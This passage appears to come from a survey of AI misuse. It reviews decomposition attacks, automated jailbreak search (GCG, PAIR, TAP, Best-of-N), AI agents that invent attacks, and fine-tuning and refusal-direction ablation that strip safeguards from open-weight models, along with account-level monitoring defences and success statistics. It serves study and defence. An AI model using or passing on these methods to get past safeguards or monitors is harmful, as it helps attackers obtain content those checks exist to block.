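Escalation ends with the model producing something it should have refused, but decomposition doesn't require this. The attacker splits a harmful project into parts that each have ordinary uses, gets them done separately, and combines the results elsewhere.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult but innocent part and an easy but malicious part. A strong model with good refusal training will do the first, and a weak model that seldom refuses can manage the second. Their main experiment aimed to produce working programs with deliberately planted security flaws. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a benign program without any mention of the flaw, and the weak model then edited the flaw in. GPT-4 judged the results on 300 such tasks.

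Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases when asked directly and 3% when it did both steps itself. Together, the two models succeeded in 43%. Llama's low score on both steps shows that the gain came from Opus's skill and not just from splitting the task. The gain also depended on the weaker model. Adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B's only from 25% to 31%.

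For tasks that were harder to divide, the researchers had the weak model invent related but harmless problems, had the strong model solve them, and then gave the solutions to the weak model as worked examples. On 130 tasks that called for a malicious hacking script, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%. An AI system invented the tasks in both experiments, and no security expert checked the programs, so the differences between success rates are more reliable than the exact rates.

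Jones and colleagues distinguish this from jailbreaking because the strong model only does work that its developer allows. The user still gets something the safeguards exist to prevent, and even a model that refused every harmful request would not prevent this. The method fails if the hardest part of a project is itself recognisably harmful, because an attacker can't present that part to a strong model as innocent work and a weak model can't do it.

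Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested decomposition on problems closer to that limit. They collected 50 hard multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% correctly when asked directly and 13% under Crescendo. When a weak model asked GPT-5 a series of smaller questions and worked out the answer from the replies, it got 45% right, or 51% after training in how to divide questions. GPT-5 answered about half of the smaller questions. Some of the right answers will have been guesses, but the safeguards still did much less against decomposition than against escalation, which they had resisted fairly well.

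### What each layer has to work with

Suppose that a developer has forbidden its model to explain how to make a certain cake. One attacker fills a prompt with hundreds of invented answers about other forbidden cakes and then asks about this one. Another starts with the history of baking and works towards it. A third asks for a sponge, a filling and an icing from three different accounts and puts the cake together at home. The safeguards described earlier would have very different material to judge:

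| Safeguard | Long prompt of examples | Escalating conversation | Three separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the latest message | The examples and the question | "Tell me more about the second one" | A question about sponge |
| The trained model | The same, with a strong pattern to continue | The whole conversation, including its own answers | A question about sponge |
| Classifier on the answer alone | The recipe | The recipe, or its last instalment | Instructions for a sponge |
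| Classifier on the whole conversation | The examples, the question and the recipe | A steady approach to the recipe | A question and answer about sponge |
| Account-level monitoring | One very strange prompt | The conversation, and any abandoned attempts | One ordinary question per account |

The long prompt is the easiest to detect, if the classifier can process all of it. The escalating conversation gets past any safeguard that checks messages one at a time, but someone who reads it from the start can tell where it is going. When the request is split into separate tasks (the last column), there is nothing suspicious for any layer to detect, because the complete recipe never exists on the developer's servers. A rule against sponge questions would mostly block harmless users.

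### Why agents make this more important

A chatbot's user has to combine the separate answers, which takes some knowledge. An agent, a model that can use software and carry out a task over many steps, does more of this work itself. It can save the result of one job in a file or database, and the next job can start from that result even if the new session has no record of the old one. Agents also spend most of their time on routine operations such as copying files, querying databases and sending messages. Harmful projects need the same operations, so a single step reveals little about whether the project is harmful.

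Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much splitting a harmful task into separate instructions helps an attacker. They built 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, invoice fraud and tampering with records, in a simulated company with working databases, chat and file storage. Another AI system divided each task into three to nine instructions so that no single one contained both an action and the details that made it harmful. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each instruction. When three independent safety classifiers checked the instructions one by one, they passed about 97% as harmless.

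The seven agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of them refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 3%. When the tasks came in pieces, these six refused at some point in only 6% to 17% of them and completed 43% to 68%. The seventh, a small open-weight model, seldom refused in either case. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in operating the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking rather than caution. If that is right, better agents will complete more of these tasks unless safeguards also improve.

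A weak model with its refusals removed completed none of the full tasks, so the attacker needed a capable agent. The experiment did not test whether a company monitoring the account would have noticed anything. Real attackers have also used the approach, including the hackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

### Reviewing conversations and accounts

The obvious defence against an attack spread over many messages is to judge them together. Anthropic's first generation of constitutional classifiers examined answers in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that attackers could evade them by scattering harmful information through a longer text and having the model reassemble it. The replacement classifier judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Running it on every exchange would take a lot of computation, so Anthropic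 first runs a much lighter check on the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier.

Defences built for single prompts can't be relied on to stop attacks spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. An automated judge scored 54% of Crescendo attacks on the protected model as successful. The judge was sometimes wrong, but the researchers confirmed by hand that the attack could succeed.

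Other groups have built monitors that track where a conversation is heading. One of them, TurnGate, looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability, so that the service can withhold that answer and allow the rest of the conversation. This suits dual-use subjects better than blocking everything related to them, but the monitor has to identify which pieces of information are dangerous in combination.

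When the parts of a request are in different conversations, the review has to cover the whole account. Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps. Their score is the chance that a detector will rate a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions. Training it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

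They then gave the detector access to a user's history. Checking only the most recent messages worked badly because earlier evidence was soon lost. So they kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and asked a larger model whether these formed a pattern. The detector's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but false alarms still increased sharply when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's traffic. An account-level detector of this quality is better suited to choosing cases for closer review than to banning people automatically.

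Account-level monitoring also depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that providers cannot always tell this from request traffic alone. They suggest getting the missing information or control from other sources, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or limits on how people can use the answers. Honest users also lose some money, privacy or convenience under each of these measures.

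None of this covers an attacker who does the malicious half of the work on a weak model they run privately, because the company behind the strong model then has only the innocent half in its records. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test a new model together with the others an attacker could get, and repeat the test as new models come out, since one company's release can make another company's older model more dangerous.

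## Automated search for jailbreaks

People can write all the jailbreaks described so far by hand, but finding one that works usually takes trial and error, which a program can do instead. In most automated attacks, the program proposes a prompt, tests it on a model, scores the reply and uses the result to revise the prompt, repeating these steps until it succeeds or runs out of tries.

The methods differ mainly in how much the attacker learns from a failed attempt, which depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the reply. One who uses a hosted model gets only text back, often just a refusal.

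| Method | Information needed | How it picks the next prompt | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | Weights of an open model | Calculates which changes should help | About 256,000, on the open model |
| PAIR (2023) | The target's replies | Another AI model rewrites the last prompt | Up to 90 |
| TAP (2023) | The target's replies | Another AI model writes several versions and a judge drops the weak ones | Often under 30 |
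| Best-of-N (2024) | Whether a reply was harmful | Makes a new random variation | Up to 10,000 |

Another AI model usually scores the replies, and its errors matter because the loop stops at the first apparent success. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six automated judges with a panel of three human experts. The judge they chose wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless replies but missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

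### Gradient search and transfer

GCG, short for "greedy coordinate gradient", adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to start its reply by agreeing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose this goal because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue, which is the weakness that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. The program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

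*L* = −log P(agreeing opening | request + added string)

*P* is the probability that the model opens its reply in the chosen way, so *L* is zero when that opening is certain. The program uses the weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how *L* would change if a different token stood at each position. The estimates are rough, so the program tests several hundred promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. For each of two small open-weight models, Zou and colleagues also optimised a single string on 25 requests at once. The string made for Vicuna 7B worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model, and the one made for Llama 2 7B worked on 84 of 100.

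An attacker cannot compute gradients for a hosted model, but a string found on one model sometimes works on another. This is called transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open-weight models and tried them on hosted ones with 388 harmful requests:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One added string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
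| At least one of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The researchers suggest that the string transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Running the search for longer improved transfer only up to a point, after which the string fitted the original models more closely and worked less well on the hosted ones.

Transfer was less reliable in later tests. Chao and colleagues found that 57% of the strings that worked on a Vicuna model also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on a newer version of GPT-4 and none on two Claude models. The strings also tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch. Prompts in ordinary language avoid that filter and seem to transfer better. Chao and colleagues' own method produces such prompts, and 27% of those it found on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4.

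### Attacker models

PAIR, short for "prompt automatic iterative refinement", uses one AI model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's score, and explains what to improve before it writes the next version. The target gets each version in a fresh conversation, so it has no record of the earlier failures. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel for up to three rounds each. PAIR broke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 harmful requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and Claude 2 on none. Successes took an average of about 24 queries on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

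TAP, or "tree of attacks with pruning", extends PAIR. In each round the attacker model writes several versions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target, then keeps the best of the rest for the next round. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, reported success on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 29 queries, while the best earlier method managed 60% with 38. When they limited the attacker to one version per round, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Leaving out the early discarding had less effect on success but nearly doubled the number of queries, which gives a developer more chance of noticing the attacker.

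### Random variation and the arithmetic of repeated tries

The Best-of-N attack resends a harmful request with small random changes to its spelling and capital letters until a reply is harmful, without using failed tries to guide later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 requests. They got harmful replies to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once in plain words, Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6%. Sending the same text repeatedly worked much less often than adding random changes.

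These models are obsolete, but the study also found a regularity that lets testers estimate the effect of a large attack from a small one:

−log(ASR) ≈ *aN*⁻ᵇ

ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of requests with at least one success in *N* tries. The constant *a* reflects how hard the model is to break on the first try, and *b* how quickly the success rate rises with more tries. Sonnet's rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, so *a* is about 3.2 and *b* about 0.28. With these values, the formula predicts 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries, it predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

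This is a much slower climb than 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.1%, 1,000 tries give about a 63% chance of success and 3,000 give about 95%. On the formula fitted to Sonnet, getting from 63% to 95% would take nearly three thousand times as many tries, rather than three times as many.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. The simple theory does describe each individual request, but some requests are far harder than others. If half of a set of requests have a 0.2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries break only 43% of the set, and no number of tries will break more than half. Real requests vary more gradually in difficulty, and as the search goes on,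 the unbroken ones are increasingly the hardest. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the law appears when the number of requests with a success chance near *p* is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ for very small *p*. Llama 3 8B did not follow the law because the attack broke it on every request, leaving no hard ones.

In the later paper *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the law is exact. He argues that the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries, so large attacks succeed more often than a fixed power law predicts. Consistent with this, the original study's forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break. Biroli's alternative model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results at 10,000. However, he tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the text,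 which a user of a hosted model cannot do.

Real tries are not independent, even for a single request, because attackers learn from refusals and similar prompts tend to fail together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discovered that one of their experiments had sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, which amounted to a single try, and they had to run everything again. Their paper, *Depth, Not Breadth*, also shows that a per-try rate can be misleading. On one open-weight model, a defence that stopped 99.8% of tries and a classifier that stopped 95.6% did about equally badly against an attacker with 100 tries at each request, who broke 12 requests out of 100 against the defence and 10 against the classifier. If the tries had been independent and the requests equally hard, the attacker would have broken about 18 and 99.

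Account bans may stop an attacker before 1,000 tries. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed try carries a 1% risk of a ban. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try would then succeed before being banned only about 9% of the time, and would need roughly 30 accounts for a 95% chance. An attack that needs 24 tries would avoid a ban almost 80% of the time. Bans therefore work best against crude searches and less well against methods such as PAIR and TAP. They do nothing if the attacker searches on a private copy of an open-weight model and sends the hosted model only the finished prompt, though that prompt must still work on the hosted model.

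A jailbreak prompt that works once may not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues reused successful Best-of-N prompts, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter score that counts a jailbreak only if it works on every one of *k* tries. At 20% per try, a prompt would work three times in a row less than 1% of the time. This unreliability matters little for getting a single answer, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who needs steady help with a long project.

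### Results on three Claude models

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, the source of the persuasion results given earlier, reports the largest of these tests on recent frontier models. The original version, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco later added Fable 5.1 and had five new judges reassess all the apparent successes.

The 7,826 harmful requests covered ten categories, from hate speech to malware. Open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks. There were four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, persuasion in a single message, and six static disguises such as ciphers and role-play. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, again with at least four of the five judges in agreement:

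| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only TAP and persuasion were tried on every request for all three models, so the last row gives the fairest comparison. The PAIR tests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were incomplete, and Franco abandoned PAIR for Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

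The adaptive attacks did far better than the static disguises, which produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5 in almost 47,000 attempts on each. Other static attacks can still work. He and Li's newer research framing succeeded on most requests to three other commercial models, whereas the disguises were well known and developers had had years to train against them.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from how often it returned nothing. Across TAP and persuasion, it answered 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP prompts that each model answered, attacks succeeded at similar rates, with 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ much more in their resistance to persuasion than to search. But a blocked prompt is still a failed attack, and if Fable 5 tended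 to block the most blatant prompts, the ones it answered were not a fair sample.

The models also failed on different subjects, so an overall average can hide a serious weakness in one area. With TAP and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about developing exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 45.6%, on psychological manipulation, and Fable 5's was 21.7%, on misinformation. On child safety, TAP's success rate fell from 18.6% on Opus 4.8 to 10.2% on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

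The exact rates depend heavily on the judges. In the original version, where two of three judges had to agree, TAP's success rate on Opus 4.8 was 11.5% instead of 8.5%. One of those three judges approved nearly everything it was shown. With the new panel, requiring all five judges to agree would cut the combined rates to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

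Most successes came in the first round or two, which Franco takes as a sign that further searching brings little, but the evidence is limited because TAP ran for only three rounds. Each success was a prompt for one particular request, not a universal jailbreak. At these rates, the methods will usually fail to get one specific answer from Fable 5, but will soon produce a harmful answer for someone who would accept any of thousands.

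### AI agents that develop attacks

PAIR and TAP use an AI model to write prompts, but a person designed the search. More capable models can plan an attack themselves. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a general instruction to jailbreak another model and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. The headline success rate of 97% is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced an answer with the most harmful grade.

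As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the 70 requests. Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13%, partly because it kept revealing its plan to the target. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 3% of requests across all the attackers, and DeepSeek-V3 with 90%. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, no model gave the most harmful grade of answer to more than about 4% of them. Some of the gain over direct requests may come from having ten turns instead of one.

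Agents can also improve the search method itself. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 received the code for 33 existing gradient attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agent's best method got 80% past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%.

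Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse when they started with only GCG. The new methods need the target's weights, but they aren't specific to one model. Some that an agent developed on three small models worked on a much larger, unrelated model when the researchers ran them with that model's weights. One of the two best agents was Kimi K2.6, a successor to the open-weight Kimi-K2.5, so safeguards on hosted models would not be enough to keep this ability from attackers.

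*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to attacks that need only the target's replies. The researchers turned 47 published jailbreaks into programs and had an agent revise and combine them and invent new ones, keeping whatever improved results on four test models. The agent improved 44 of the 47, and their average success rate rose from 19% to 47%. Patched attacks can therefore still be useful as parts of new ones.

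The improved attacks also worked on other models, but unevenly. On three models that the agent had not used during development, a selection of them had an average success rate of 65%, compared with 38% for the best of the original attacks. One attack that had succeeded 97% of the time in development succeeded only 12% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents compensated by choosing among the attacks as they went. With at most ten queries per request, they succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

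These rates are much higher than Franco's, but the two studies used different targets, requests and judges. Ma and colleagues used only 50 requests and a single judge model, though they checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. They reported no results for Opus 4.8 or either Fable model. Still, their revised version of TAP averaged 82% across seven models, which suggests that tests using the 2023 version underestimate what an attacker using current methods can do.

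Automated search can also target the classifiers around a hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute developed one such method, boundary point jailbreaking, which Zhu and colleagues described in May 2026 as the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers. The search sends many queries that the classifier flags, so a developer that monitors accounts may notice it before it succeeds.

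## Removing safeguards from open-weight models and through fine-tuning

The attacks described so far change a model's input, but someone who has the weights can change the model itself. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so they can train it away or suppress it without having to find a persuasive prompt. A change to the weights affects every later conversation, while a prompt that works on one request may fail on the next.

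*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of a Chinese open-weight model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It treats the results for jailbreak prompts as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Further training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Developers teach models to refuse in much the same way, using thousands or even millions of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on ten examples could undo most of this refusal training.

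The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. They then sent each model 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade. Before fine-tuning, that share was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the system prompt.

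| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with answers | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples of total obedience (best result) | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| A popular set of ordinary instructions | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The first of these attacks cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test requests did not overlap with the ten training examples, so the models had not simply memorised bad answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only relatively superficial changes to the models.

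The last row matters to honest customers, who can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful works against its training to refuse.

### Fine-tuning through a developer's own service

When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples and can use the altered model but never receives the weights. The company can therefore screen the examples, add some of its own and test the altered model. Qi and colleagues tried all three measures and found that each could be bypassed or had limited effect.

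OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The company's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst grade, so a stricter screen was possible. But the obedience examples passed every screen, including GPT-4, because they contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to adopt a new identity that prioritized following instructions.

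Mixing in examples of refusals helped more. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate of the most harmful answers from 92% to 23%, still far above the original model's 2%. Testing the finished model can also mislead. The researchers trained one version to refuse harmful requests unless they included certain trigger words. It gave answers of the most harmful grade to 4% of test requests without the trigger words and 63% of those with them.

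Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing and said the company might add protections. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, still lists fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that can create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate. Because the altered model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company can still check its answers with a classifier that the customer's training has not touched, and it can close the customer's account.

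### Suppressing the refusal direction

The second method requires no examples of harmful answers. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's average position for 128 harmful instructions with its average for 128 harmless ones. The difference between two such averages is a direction, and the paper found one in each model that largely controlled refusal.

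Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction by removing the part of the model's activity that lay along it and leaving the rest alone. This is like removing the north-south part of every step a walker takes, so that the walker can still move east or west but not north or south.

The researchers tested this on 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and refusals fell sharply once the direction was removed. The researchers also added the direction while the models processed harmless requests. One model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". This second test is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

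Editing the weights can make the change permanent. Edited versions of three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 78% to 84% of a standard set of 159 harmful tasks. Edited Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% under Meta's default system prompt and 61% to 80% without it. The higher range is the relevant one because anyone running a private copy can leave out the system prompt.

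General ability hardly changed. These are the scores of one of the largest models, Llama 3 70B:

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 61.8% | 59.5% |

TruthfulQA scores fell consistently across the models, perhaps because that test covers subjects close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which harmful fine-tuning did little damage to general ability. Jailbreak prompts can worsen a model's answers more. Public ones that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often made its answers less detailed.

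Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. The researchers argued that publishing the method did not substantially change the risk, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They warned that their results might not hold for larger models, and that the direction might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Later work suggests that the single direction is one effective way to control refusal, but not a full account of how it works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused, but removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises research from 2025 which found that families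 of directions could control refusal and that recognising harm was separate from refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar separation in role-play jailbreaks.

This may help to explain why altered models still refuse some requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. An attacker who wants a higher rate can choose a more compliant version or combine methods.

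### How soon altered versions appear and how far they spread

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Three days later, a start-up launched a version with the refusals removed, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The start-up aimed this version at developers frustrated by the caution of models such as Fable 5, but the modified model still declined to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

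This is a single case. Garcia and colleagues recorded when each altered model appeared but did not measure the delay after the original's release. Their study does show how much easier it has become to alter models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, they counted 3,471 altered models on the largest public platform, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new altered models a month until November 2025, when a new tool made it possible to alter a model with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. These totals are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the models and no human checked the results.

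Most of these models are much less capable than a frontier system. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3 is far larger. KIberblick says it needs at least 217 GB and calls the hardware barrier brutal, but an attacker can rent machines. In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Vonk (2026) puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is far more than $5, but still little for an organised criminal group.

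Download figures are scarcer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models that averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few popular models can dominate the average, and one person or automated system can download the same model many times. These figures also predate the releases of 2026.

Removing altered models from a platform has had limited effect. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models stayed up. Its rules prohibit models designed for malicious hacking, and a model that does not refuse requests is not necessarily designed for that.

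Garcia and colleagues found that three accounts had published 52% of the repackaged copies, so a platform could slow distribution more effectively by targeting those accounts than the many people who make the originals. One of the three later disappeared from the platform, but copies of its models survived elsewhere. Takedowns might still keep altered models from less skilled users. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the altered models to everyone.

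### Attempts to make safeguards survive tampering

Z.ai's two weeks of strengthening seem to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker adds that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers had removed its refusals. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI found related weaknesses in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits, so an attacker may not need to alter the model for such work.

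A more ambitious approach is to train a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo its safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues pointed to early work of this kind on small models. AISI later reported only limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic research. Such defences are difficult because the attacker has the whole model and can try as many changes as their resources allow, without anyone watching. A defence that makes one kind of fine-tuning harder must also withstand other training data, longer training and direct edits to the weights.

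Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker who removes the refusals gets access to it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which a novice may be unable to do. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is still unclear how precise and effective this is in practice. Qi and colleagues cautioned that a model may still work out harmful things from suitable material. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt.

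Filtering training data seems better suited to specialised biology than to hacking. A developer could leave out papers on making a pathogen more dangerous and lose little that most customers want, but attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and KIberblick reports that the company said the model's hacking abilities then developed faster than expected.

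### The case for and against releasing the weights

Defenders of open release point out that open models trail the best closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On hacking tasks the lag was four to seven months, as AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

This lag gives defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic tried to create one by limiting its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Vonk recounts. Five months is enough time to fix many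 flaws, but it doesn't help an organisation that takes a year to install the fixes.

Open models also help defenders directly, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can use a private copy to look for weaknesses in its own systems without sending sensitive data to an AI company, and a security tester may want an altered version because the original refuses legitimate work. However, attackers have equal access to the same models.

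Harm from GLM-5.3 has also been hard to demonstrate. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that no attacks took place, because a private copy leaves no records with the developer and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Garcia and colleagues also classed a quarter of the 1,643 public applications they found using altered models as explicitly malicious, though they again relied on an AI classifier.

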